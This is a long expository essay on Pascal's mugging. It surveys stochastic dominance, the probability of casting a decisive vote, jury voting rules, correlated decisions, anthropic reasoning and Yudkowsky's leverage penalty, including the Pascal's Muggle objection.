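Under this approach, when the stakes are cosmically large, such as 10^50 future people, people should act on a very small probability if good evidence supports it, but may ignore an equally small one that is only a guess. No evidence about strangers in alleys is precise enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 3^^^3 from zero, or from much larger probabilities, so people may ignore a stranger's promise, however large the number in it, if nothing else supports it. But the approach gives no reason to refuse the five-dollar ticket with a known one in 10^30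 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives.

Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a related rule, under which people set aside everything they know to be false and then maximise expected utility. If Pascal knows that the mugger has no magical powers, the mugger's promise is worth nothing to him, however large the promised reward. The dispute is then whether he can know that while still thinking there is some chance he is wrong.

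### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a much weaker requirement than maximising expected value. A person may choose any option unless another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because both have a 1/2 chance of paying at least $1 but only the first can pay $2.

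Almost every theory of rational choice accepts that people should avoid dominated options. Tarsney makes the unusual claim that rationality requires nothing more. This seems far too permissive, since it would let someone prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. He replies that people who care about the total value of the world are deeply uncertain about how much value it contains apart from their choice. Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt also relies on the effect of this uncertainty.

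A gamble has an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Taken alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing. But suppose the person is unsure how many good lives the rest of the world contains, and every exact number near some target has about a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If the rest of the world is one or two lives short of the target, winning brings the total up to at least the target. The chance of being that close and winning is 1/2 × 2/1,000, or about one in 1,000. Losing brings the total below the target only if the rest of the world exactly meets it. The chance of exactly meeting it and losing is 1/2 × 1/1,000, or about one in 2,000.

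The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching the target. If it does so for every target, it dominates doing nothing. This holds if the probabilities of possible totals never differ by more than a factor of two within a span of three lives. Tarsney thinks real uncertainty is at least this smooth, because no one has evidence that makes one exact total for the universe much more likely than the next.

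To show why distant uncertainty should matter, he imagines that Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for sure or a 10% chance of 1,500. He might reasonably choose the 100 years because they are guaranteed. Now suppose a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, with an even chance that it adds more than 10,000 of one or the other. He no longer has a guarantee of 100 happy years, so he loses his reason for playing safe, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching that total or any other.

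For ordinary choices, stochastic dominance comes very close to expected value. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of their best estimate. They can take a gamble with a 1/2 chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two people. Expected value favours the gamble if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and stochastic dominance requires it above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead, expected value favours it above 0.025%, but stochastic dominance doesn't require it until the chance is about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

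If a gamble's probability of success is small enough, no prize is large enough to make the gamble compulsory. Suppose a person can either take a long shot or save one life for sure, and their uncertainty about the rest of the world spans about a billion lives. For a target near the middle of that range, the sure life makes the difference if the rest of the world is exactly one life short, and the chance of that is roughly one in a billion. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching the target by more than its own probability of success. If that probability is well below one in a billion, the long shot does not dominate, and the person may choose either option.

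This limit avoids the partition problem because it applies to the combined probability of all the good outcomes. It also changes with the value of the alternative. By Kosonen's malaria figures, five dollars saves about a thousandth of a life, so the limit for the five-dollar ticket would be about one in 10^12. The ticket's one in 10^30 chance is far below that, so a person may decline it.

Once a prize is much larger than the background uncertainty, making it larger still has almost no effect. Tarsney's rule therefore treats 10^50 and 3^^^3 lives alike, as long as the uncertainty spans only billions of lives. If the probability of saving either number is below the limit, a person may take or refuse the chance, but if it is well above the limit, they must prefer the chance to saving one life for sure. The limit falls as the uncertainty grows. Tarsney regards a billion lives as a conservative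 figure for the uncertainty, and if the true range were 10^30, the rule could require people to give up a sure life for a chance only slightly better than one in 10^30. The rule would give almost no protection from such demands to someone whose uncertainty spread over mathematically large totals.

Tarsney expects critics to complain that the rule still requires too many long shots. He replies that the case for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities, so he would treat this result as a discovery about what people should do. This is a fair reply to someone who shares his view of background uncertainty. But a person who cares only about the difference they make, not about the total value of the world, has no such uncertainty, and for them the rule permits the odd preference for 10 lives over 1,000.

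### Planning for one's own mistakes

An agent who follows the expected-value rule may still be able to resist some muggers by allowing for errors in applying it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a conversation between Pascal and his friend Arnauld. A gang is preying on people like Pascal, and he will probably meet another mugger tomorrow. Arnauld asks him to plan his response now, bearing in mind that he may misjudge the mugger's honesty.

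In their simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^-20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he can only guess, and whatever he estimates, the true chance averages about 5 × 10^-17. The mugger asks for his estimate, then offers enough happy days that handing over the wallet, which is worth one day, seems to bring 1.5 days in expectation.

| Pascal's estimate | Happy days offered | Expected days, allowing for error | Best plan |
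|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | About 0.75 | Refuse |
| 10^-20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | About 7,500 | Accept |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. He finds this bizarre, but it follows from the model. If his estimate is unusually low, it is probably too low, and the mugger has set the offer to match it. Pascal objects that if his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them when he has to decide. Arnauld replies that in real life they are worth something, and that Pascal could also make mistakes about how much to trust them.

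A more realistic model gives a reason to expect overestimates. Suppose Pascal is as likely to overestimate a probability by a factor of ten as to underestimate it by the same factor. If the true probability is 10^-15, his estimates might be 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14, which average 3.7 × 10^-15 because the high estimate raises the average more than the low one reduces it. So he should lower some of his higher estimates, but still raise those that seem surprisingly low.

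Such corrections could matter when the stakes are cosmically large. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that prevent fevers and a speculative attempt to build "magical machines" that would help far more people. If they have overestimated the project's chance of success, correcting for this may be enough to favour the nets. But the correction always changes an estimate by a finite factor. In the simplest model, Bostrom's original offer is still worth about 50 days after the correction, so Pascal should accept it. And if a mugger can offer 3^^^3 days, no correction of a plausible size will make the offer worth less than a wallet.

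## What it is for a choice to be pivotal

The mugger claims that the fate of 3^^^3 people depends on one person's five dollars. Rules for handling risk do not address whether this claim is true. To judge how probable it is, we need to know what would make it true.

Whether a choice is pivotal depends on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, including how other people would have responded, and not on who deserves the credit.

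### Making a difference and having a share

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) uses rescue cases to show why the two questions can have different answers. Flood water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform could raise the miners' lift with their weight. You and four others can reach the platform, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If all five of you went to the platform and divided the credit equally, your share would be twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners without you, so if you joined them, you would save no more miners and the ten other people would die.

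In a second case, only three others can reach the platform, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your equal share of the hundred miners is now twenty-five lives, so someone who counts shares would go elsewhere. But the lift won't move without you, so joining saves a hundred people and leaving saves fifty.

Each of the four rescuers in this second case is pivotal for all hundred miners. Adding up their individual effects gives 400 lives, although only a hundred people were in danger. Parfit sees no problem with this, because each figure measures what would change if one person acted differently, and these figures need not add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins the votes of two judges out of three. Either judge could have changed the result, so each is fully responsible for the win.

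Sometimes nobody is pivotal. If five people stand on the platform, any one of them could step off and the miners would still survive. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference. Parfit still thinks both act wrongly, because together they kill him. Someone can therefore have a moral reason to act, or not to act, without being pivotal.

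Having the power to bring something about doesn't make a person pivotal either. Suppose you can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. You should save the arm if someone else will certainly save the life when you don't, but nobody else can save the arm. Likewise, if the man in the alley would get his five dollars from the next passer-by, nobody will die because you refused him, even if his story is true.

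Some contributions make a small difference for certain rather than a large difference with a small probability. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded men will share the water equally. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, but no contributor determines whether anyone gets a drink.

### The chance of casting a deciding vote

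People rarely know in advance whether a choice will be pivotal, so they have to estimate the probability. Elections are the best-studied case. Suppose n other people each vote for one of two candidates, n is even, and a coin toss settles a tie. One more vote matters only if the others split evenly.

Let f be the density of the uncertain vote share, which measures how much probability lies near each possible share. The possible shares are 1/n apart, so the chance of an exact tie is about

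f(1/2) × 1/n

If the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, f is 5 throughout that range, and the chance of a tie is 5/n. With 100 million other voters, that is one in 20 million.

The benefit of electing the better candidate grows with the population. If it is worth b to the average citizen, and roughly everyone votes, the total is about n × b. A vote that breaks a tie secures only half of this in expectation, because the better candidate might have won the coin toss anyway. The expected benefit of voting is therefore

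½ × (n × b) × f(1/2)/n = ½ × b × f(1/2)

The n cancels, so with f at 5 and a benefit of $100 per citizen, a vote is worth $250 to the public whether the electorate is a town of 10,000 or a country of 100 million.

Parfit made the same argument when there were 200 million Americans, using a rough figure of one in 100 million for the chance that a voter in a large marginal state would decide the election. On those numbers, voting is worthwhile if the better president would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up by voting.

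Setting a lower bound on the probability of a tie requires very little information. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Ord assumes only that the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak. This means that on at least one side of 50%, the probabilities never fall as the result moves from a landslide towards a tie. With n voters, that side contains about n/2 possible results, and their combined probability is at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie must be at least as probable as the average of these results, so its probability is at least 2p/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, this lower bound is 1/(5n).

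Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, derives a lower bound of 1/n from the same 10% chance by also assuming that, if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that they come within ten percentage points of their opponent. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, favourites who lost came that close about 92% of the time.

A popular alternative model gives very different answers. It treats each vote as the toss of a coin whose bias is known exactly. If each voter has a probability r of choosing the favourite, the chance of a tie is about

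√(2/(πn)) × (4r(1 − r))^(n/2)

When r is exactly 0.5, the second factor is 1, and the chance falls only in proportion to 1/√n. When r is 0.505, the number in brackets is 0.9999, and raising it to the power n/2 makes the chance fall exponentially as n grows.

| Other voters | Share anywhere from 40% to 60% | Known bias of 50% | Known bias of 50.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 207 |
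| 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 6.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 5 × 10^2,175 |

The philosopher Jason Brennan used a model with a bias of 50.5% to argue that voting to change the outcome is futile. For the 122 million voters in the 2004 presidential election, the model gives a chance of a deciding vote below one in 10^2,659, so a vote is worth almost nothing even if the better candidate's victory is worth $33 billion. Barnett calculates that the same vote is worth about $135 if the chance is 1/n instead.

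The model wrongly assumes that anyone could know the bias so precisely. It implies that a candidate polling at 49.5% has less than one chance in 10^2,652 of winning or tying, yet such candidates sometimes win. Ord adds that in 1985 control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, depended on a single vote in one province. Brennan (2020), in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting*, acknowledges that researchers now generally use other estimates.

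It can also be a mistake to assume that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* (Liron and Enoch 2023) describes a candidate who will get about 52% of the vote, or about 48% if a guru tells 4% of the electorate to switch sides. A tie is then less likely than either a narrow win or a narrow loss.

How much this matters depends on how closely the results cluster around the two peaks. Suppose the peaks are equally likely and each is a bell curve. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is one percentage point, f(1/2) is about 5.4, slightly higher than in the flat case. If it is half a point, f(1/2) is about 0.03, and a vote is worth 200 times less. In both cases, the chance of a tie is proportional to 1/n, so the size of the electorate still cancels.

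In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state-by-state forecasts made a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. The president needs a majority of the electoral votes that the states award, so they multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for a win by the probability that the vote there would be tied if it was. The average voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had about a one in 10 million chance. In pakremp's forecast for the 2016 election, for example, New Hampshire had a 4% chance of being critical and a one in 40,000 chance of a tie in that event. Multiplying these gives a vote there about a one in a million chance of deciding the result.

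These are small probabilities of large effects, but they come from polls and past elections. The cancellation occurs because the people an election affects are roughly the people who vote in it, so a larger population also means more people who might have decided the result. In the mugger's story, 3^^^3 people depend on a single wallet, and nothing in the story gives a reason to include a factor of 1/n in the probability. A leverage penalty would have to build that factor into the prior.

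### Choosing as if pivotal

Once a voter is in the polling booth, voting for one candidate takes no more effort than voting for the other. If the vote isn't pivotal, both options lead to the same result, so only the pivotal cases can favour one of them. The voter should therefore ask which choice would be better if it decided the election, while still believing that the chance of this is only one in 60 million.

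The probability matters again when one option costs more. If the better candidate's victory is worth $10 billion to the public, a tie-breaking vote is worth $5 billion in expectation. Someone who believed their vote would break a tie could justify spending almost that much to reach the polls. If the chance of breaking a tie were one in 10 million, they could justify spending only $500. The mugger asks for money, so his victim cannot decide whether to pay just by imagining that the story is true.

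Supposing that a choice is pivotal can also change what a person should believe about other things. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) show that poorly informed voters may do better to abstain even when voting is free. Take an election with two voters who want the same thing. One knows which candidate is better, and the other is 90% sure that it is the incumbent. If the second voter abstains, the better candidate always wins. If the second voter supports the incumbent, there is a 90% chance that the vote adds to a victory and a 10% chance that it creates a tie, which the worse candidate wins half the time. The second vote therefore affects the result only when the incumbent is the worse candidate, so it can only do harm.

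The effect does not require anyone to be completely ignorant or fully informed. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, citizens have varying amounts of expertise and each leans towards one of two policies, but many still abstain. Other citizens are more likely to support the better policy, so a policy that needs one more vote is more likely to be the worse one.

Suppose a court needs twelve guilty votes to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and each juror has a separate piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time. If one juror's evidence points to innocence, that evidence on its own makes the odds of innocence 4 to 1.

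But this juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they are voting according to their own evidence, those votes provide a likelihood ratio of 4^11 to 1 in favour of guilt. The juror's own evidence of innocence reduces this by a factor of 4, to 4^10, or about a million to one. The juror should therefore vote guilty. The juror can do so without believing that the defendant is guilty or that the others all voted guilty, because the million-to-one odds apply only if they did, and otherwise the juror's vote makes no difference.

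Under majority rule, by contrast, one vote among thirteen jurors decides the verdict only if the other twelve split six to six. Their evidence then cancels out and the odds of innocence remain 4 to 1, so the juror should vote to acquit.

However, if all twelve jurors under the unanimity rule reason that they should vote guilty, their votes no longer provide evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) models jurors who take each other's reasoning into account. It finds that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) replies that this model leaves out mistrials and communication between jurors.

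There is some evidence that people reason this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people faced a similar problem, and under the unanimity rule many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed the other way. The model fit individual votes better than group decisions.

### When other people reason alike

Testing whether a choice is pivotal means considering it alone, which can hide what several people could achieve together. In a case from Parfit, two people each choose between two actions. The result is best if both choose the second action, second best if both choose the first, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose the first, neither can improve the result by switching alone. Parfit says each should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded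 the others.

Now suppose that the two people can't communicate but reason in exactly the same way. Each can expect the other to make the same choice, so their choices won't mismatch, and the second action seems clearly better. Their choices are correlated, so learning what one person chose is evidence about what the other chose, even though neither choice causes the other.

Correlation between people's decisions multiplies the effort involved as well as the benefits. In the election with 100 million other voters and a vote share anywhere from 40% to 60%, a single vote has about a one in 40 million chance of changing the winner, after allowing for the coin toss. If 10,000 people with the same preference would all make the same decision about voting, their votes together have about a one in 4,000 chance. But 10,000 people also have to make the trip to the polls. The expected benefit and the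 effort are both 10,000 times larger, so if voting was worthwhile for one person, it is worthwhile for all of them.

The verdict can change when the effects of people's choices don't simply add together. In the first rescue, suppose that each of the five people leaves because they expect the other four to raise the lift, so nobody stays and the miners drown.

### Enormous stakes without a pivotal person

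Christiano applied this kind of reasoning to Soares's question about 3^^^3 happy people whose fate depends on one choice. If a universe could contain a pivotal decision that affects 3^^^3 people, he argued, it could also contain 3^^^3 people in normal situations, making their own correlated decisions and eating 3^^^3 sandwiches. He concluded that the stakes of everything would then be "similarly mathematically big", and Soares agreed.

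Nobody in the second universe has unusual power, and each person's lunch affects only that person. But if 3^^^3 people will skip lunch whenever you do, and you count all their choices as part of what is at stake in yours, then your skipping lunch counts as 3^^^3 missed lunches. In this sense, the stakes of an ordinary decision are as large as those of the decision the mugger describes.

The comparison between the two then depends on the probabilities and on what each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose that paying the mugger means going without a sandwich, and that saving a life is worth a million sandwiches. Suppose also that you assign a probability of 10^-310 to his story and 10^-300 to a universe in which 3^^^3 people make the same choice as you and gain nothing by paying.

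| | Pivotal universe | Ordinary universe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10^-310 | 10^-300 |
| Effect of paying, in sandwiches | Gain of 10^6 × 3^^^3 | Loss of 3^^^3 |
| Contribution to expected value | Gain of 10^-304 × 3^^^3 | Loss of 10^-300 × 3^^^3 |

The expected loss is 10,000 times the expected gain, so you should keep your lunch. The number 3^^^3 appears on both sides and cancels out. If the mugger's story had a probability of 10^-305 instead, the expected gain would be ten times the expected loss, and you should pay. Christiano's point therefore doesn't rule out paying, but it does mean that a vast number in a story isn't enough to make the story dominate the calculation. The ordinary universe also needs fewer special assumptions, because it has to be enormous but doesn't have to contain a man who will use magical powers only if he is paid five dollars.

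This can matter even if the correlation is weak. If only one person in 10^100 would choose as you do, the ordinary universe still contains 3^^^3/10^100 such people. On any useful scale that is very close to 3^^^3, but the difference still shifts the balance of the table, because the loss is divided by 10^100 while the gain is not. The balance depends on how many people share the choice for each person the pivotal choice would affect, which determines how many would have the same evidence of being pivotal and be mistaken.

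This changes for someone who counts only what their own act causes, as causal decision theory recommends. Your choice about lunch doesn't cause anyone else to eat or go hungry, so in the ordinary universe you lose only one sandwich by skipping it, however many people do the same. The mugger's offer is still worth 10^-304 × 3^^^3 sandwiches in expectation, but the expected loss from accepting it no longer grows to match.

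For someone who reasons causally, a choice has enormous stakes only if they are pivotal. They can agree that a universe of 3^^^3 people contains an enormous amount of value, but if they are not pivotal, almost none of it depends on them.

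## Lowering the probability of hypotheses that give one person great influence

However large a universe is, only a tiny share of its inhabitants can each settle the fate of 3^^^3 others. The economist Robin Hanson suggested using this fact against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugging*. Because such positions are rare, people should start with a very low probability of holding one, and that probability should be lower the more people the position affects. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

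### Counting the positions

In his 2013 version of the argument, Yudkowsky counts a person as solely responsible for an outcome only if the chain of causes runs through no more than ten people's decisions. At most ten people can therefore be solely responsible for any one outcome. He also assumes that each person's fate depends on at most ten such outcomes.

Suppose a universe contains N people. There are then at most 10 × 10 × N, or 100N, ways to pair a person with someone who settles their fate. Anyone who settles the fate of X people uses up X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can hold such a position. The chance that a randomly chosen person holds one is at most

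(100N/X) × 1/N = 100/X

The size of the population cancels out, and multiplying this chance by the X people at stake cancels X too, leaving at most 100 people in expectation. The mugger gains nothing by promising 3^^^^3 lives instead of 3^^^3, because the larger promise is less probable by the same factor that makes it more valuable. The limits of ten are arbitrary, but raising them to a thousand would only raise the 100 to a million.

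The argument needs some limit on how many people can share responsibility for the same outcome. In Parfit's second rescue, all four people on the platform are pivotal for the same hundred miners. In an election decided by one vote, every voter on the winning side is pivotal for the whole country. If half of a vast population could be pivotal at once, counting positions would give no reason to think that pivotal positions are rare. Hanson's argument covers claims like the mugger's, where the fates of 3^^^3 people depend on whether one person hands over a wallet.

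*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the promise, to bound an agent's losses. An obvious objection to choosing a prior because it stops muggers is that probabilities should describe the world, even if that causes problems for the utilities. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 post made this objection by adapting his slogan, replying that the probability distribution is "even less up for grabs" than the utility function. Hanson tries to meet this standard with his counting argument, which relies on a fact about the world, the rarity of pivotal positions.

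### Being one person among many

Inferring "I am probably not pivotal" from "few people are pivotal" requires a further assumption about how to reason from being one observer among many. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) discusses the two main candidates. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers in some suitable class in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give a possible world more weight the more observers with your evidence it contains.

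Suppose there are two possible worlds, in each of which a mugger makes his offer to exactly one person, but only one of the muggers is honest. Before you consider your own place in either world, you think the honest mugger's world is 10^50 times less probable than the liar's.

| | Honest mugger | Lying mugger |
|---|---|---|
| People in the world | 3^^^3 | 10^11 |
| People who hear the offer | 1 | 1 |
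| Chance of being that person, under SSA | 1/3^^^3 | 1/10^11 |
| Weight for observers with your evidence, under SIA | 1 | 1 |

After you hear the offer, the odds that the mugger is honest under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, become 10^-50 × 10^11/3^^^3, or 10^-39/3^^^3. Paying him saves about 10^-39 lives in expectation, so you should keep your money. SIA removes this penalty, so the odds stay at 10^-50 and paying him saves 10^-50 × 3^^^3 lives in expectation, which is still almost 3^^^3 on any useful scale.

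A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out that Hanson himself accepts SIA. Under SIA, the world in which the mugger is honest becomes less probable only relative to worlds in which vast numbers of people have the same evidence, because SIA raises the probability of those worlds but not of the honest mugger's.

In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen argues that anyone who counts all lives equally should reason as SIA recommends. Suppose one person or two people exist, with equal probability, and everyone who exists is offered a bet that wins $1 if there are two people and loses $2 if there is one. If everyone accepts, the total gain is $2 in the two-person world and the total loss is $2 in the one-person world. The bets break even on average, so someone who cares about the total should bet as if the two-person world were twice as likely. SIA gives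 these odds, while SSA gives even odds. People who add up lives without limit are the most exposed to the mugger, and if Mennen is right, they also have the least reason to assume SSA, which would protect them.

SIA has serious problems of its own. It multiplies the weight of the hypothesis that your closet contains Graham's number of exact copies of you by Graham's number, so a far-fetched hypothesis can dominate a person's beliefs as well as their choices. And if the expected population is infinite, as Mennen thinks it is for anyone who takes such hypotheses seriously, SIA gives no definite probabilities.

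### Pigs, paperclips and bystanders

Hanson read the 2013 post and agreed with its main point, but expected people to find scenarios where the solution fails. Michael Vassar had already suggested one in the comments on the original post. Instead of killing people, the mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If the class of observers includes only humans, the pigs don't make it any less likely that a random member of the class would be the mugger's victim, so there is no penalty. Widening the class to everything that can suffer restores the penalty, but then you have to reason as if you might have been a pig.

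The mugger could also threaten a single person with 3^^^3 years of pain. A class of moments of experience, rather than whole lives, would deal with this, because almost none of those moments would come before the victim's decision. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* raises a harder case, in which one person suffers with an intensity of 3^^^3. This threat adds no people and need not add any time. Another commenter asked about an agent that wants only paperclips and is offered 3^^^^3 paperclips, which no class of observers includes.

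Yudkowsky's solution is to count causal nodes instead of observers. Causal nodes are the points in the network of causes and effects that makes up a universe. If the network is finite, a random node has at most a 100/3^^^3 chance of holding a unique position with respect to 3^^^3 others. This limit applies to the paperclips, since making and keeping them involves causes and effects. It applies to the intense suffering only if pain on that scale requires vastly more activity in whatever feels it, which nobody has established. The argument fails if the network is infinite, and Yudkowsky suggests that infinity itself may be the problem.

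Another reader noticed that the influence penalty resembles a penalty for specifying a person's location. Picking out one person among N takes about log2 N bits, which lowers a simplicity prior by a factor of N. In a universe of 3^^^3 people, hardly anyone is within earshot of the mugger's offer, so a bystander who overhears it is in about as improbable a location as the victim, and both should doubt the mugger equally. A penalty on influence alone would leave the bystander, who can't save anybody, free to believe a story that the victim has to reject.

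### Evidence that ordinary life supplies

A very low prior need not prevent belief. Yudkowsky tests the penalty on the idea that people on Earth are responsible for the future of every galaxy their descendants could reach, which he puts very loosely at 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, each for a century at most. If ten such groups could each settle the same fate, the prior probability of being in this position is about

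10 × 10^11/10^80 = 10^-68

A person needs about 226 bits of evidence to overcome this prior, which means having experiences that are 10^68 times as probable for a human on the early Earth as for a random inhabitant from all of history. Looking around the room provides enough evidence. If we take what we see at face value, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries contain anything like a room on the early Earth, although more would if later civilisations simulated their ancestors.

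Further claims to influence lower the probability little by comparison. Suppose 10,000 people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that prevents human extinction and so saves that future. A random human has a one in 10^7 chance of being among them, which adds only about 23 bits of improbability. Yudkowsky concludes that most clever arguments for doubting that such a person is important would also require that person to doubt that they live on Earth. William MacAskill applies a similar prior to whole generations and is more sceptical about the present generation's influence.

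Evidence can therefore establish that someone has influence over a cosmically large number of people, but not over 3^^^3. Yudkowsky assumes that a person takes in a megabit per second, or about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. If each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of error, it can favour a hypothesis by at most about a trillion to one, and all the bits together by at most about 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. Yudkowsky allows a much higher limit of 10^(10^26) to one. An exponential tower of five threes exceeds even that limit, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes.

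Probability theory does not impose this ceiling. A person could assign a probability of 1/3^^^3 to ever seeing a blue hole in the sky if the mugger was lying, and one glance at such a hole would then convince them. But they would have to be equally certain that no dream, drug or illness could ever make them see one.

### Pascal's Muggle

Yudkowsky himself raised the most vivid objection to the penalty. He imagines a character called Pascal's Muggle, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. The Muggle replies that the prior probability of affecting so many people is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream.

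The Muggle now accepts that the man may be a Matrix Lord, but remains certain that he is lying about the googolplex. Overcoming the prior would take about a googol bits of evidence. No experience can supply that much, because it will always be more probable that the Muggle's neurons rearranged themselves by accident and produced a false experience. The mugger offers to move the planets and let observatories confirm it, but this would not help either, so he gives up and vanishes.

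A few days later, a colleague of the Muggle at a physics institute announces a theory of dark energy. Its equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run computations that support about a googolplex of people. Those people would exist only if humanity avoids destroying itself first, so everyone now alive would have some influence over whether they exist. The Muggle therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

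This is worse than the scene in the alley, because nobody is asking for money and the evidence is of the kind that normally settles questions in physics. Someone who derives the penalty from SSA can still accept the equations if they conclude that something will prevent the googolplex of people from ever existing, since early humans would be less exceptional in a short history. But they would then be treating a successful theory of dark energy as a reason to predict disaster.

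### Paying a man one does not believe

Yudkowsky's partial reply is that the victim can hand over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Suppose the victim starts with a probability of 1/3^^^3 that the offer is honest, then sees the sky open, which is a billion times more probable if the offer is honest. The probability rises to about 10^9/3^^^3, which is still negligible. But because 3^^^3 lives are at stake, paying saves about a billion lives in expectation.

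If the mugger had offered 3^^^4 lives, the victim would still expect to save a billion, so the decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky thinks this behaviour is less stupid than the Muggle's, but suspects that the reasoning is too clever. He is nervous that someone would pay despite believing that the payment has such a tiny chance of doing any good.

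The same reasoning causes trouble even before the sky opens. A 1/3^^^3 chance of saving 3^^^3 lives has an expected value of one life saved. At five dollars, that is far more cost-effective than malaria prevention, which costs about $4,000 per life on Kosonen's figures. In Yudkowsky's version, the victim haggles and offers a penny to save 3^^^3/500 lives. The probability of affecting that many people is 500/3^^^3, so the expected number of lives saved is still one.

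A person can't avoid this by using the leverage penalty alone. If every hypothesis that offers influence over N people has a probability of 1/N, each contributes one life to the expected total. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a simplicity prior. A hypothesis that takes L bits to describe and gives one person influence over N others gets a probability proportional to

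2^-L × 1/N

Multiplying by N leaves each hypothesis contributing 2^-L to the expected number of people. These contributions add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of a longer one, which is a standard condition on such programming languages. The expected number of people therefore stays finite, however fast N grows with the length of the description.

De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply here, because a prior that depends on the stakes has no computable positive lower bound. An agent could only approximate such a prior.

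The simplicity penalty also undermines the partial reply to the Muggle. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to describe, its probability starts at about 10^-100/3^^^3. A billion-to-one likelihood ratio raises this to 10^-91/3^^^3, so paying saves only an expected 10^-91 lives, and the victim should refuse even under the burning sky.

### A world that would fit the penalty

Yudkowsky also asked whether any state of reality could make the combined prior correct. His best guess begins with Max Tegmark's idea of a multiverse in which every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe would have an amount of realness that halves with each extra bit in its description, and each of its causal nodes would have an equal share of that amount. A node in a universe of 3^^^3 nodes would have 1/3^^^3 of that universe's realness. If a person were equally likely to be any unit of realness, their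 probability of being a particular node would match the combined prior.

Yudkowsky calls the quantity "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, himself included, mistakes the proposal for an explanation. He finds some encouragement in quantum mechanics, where a conserved total appears to be divided among many outcomes in a similar way. But the proposal works only if every universe is finite or there is some rule for dividing a finite amount among infinitely many nodes. A comment on *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* explains why there may be no natural rule. If an infinite universe is much the same everywhere, no place in it is easier to specify than any other, and no finite amount of information can specify one.

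### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky expects that if the sky opened, he would pay and also question his prior. He thinks that someone with a sensible prior who assigns a probability of 10^-100 to a claim distinctive enough to write down in advance should almost never then see evidence of 10^10 to one in its favour. By Bayes's theorem, that evidence would raise the probability only to about 10^-90. Yudkowsky would suspect that the evidence was weaker than it looked or that 10^-100 was a mistake. If he had put the odds against something at a quadrillion to one and then saw billion-to-one evidence for it, he might decide that the quadrillion was wrong instead of settling on one in a million.

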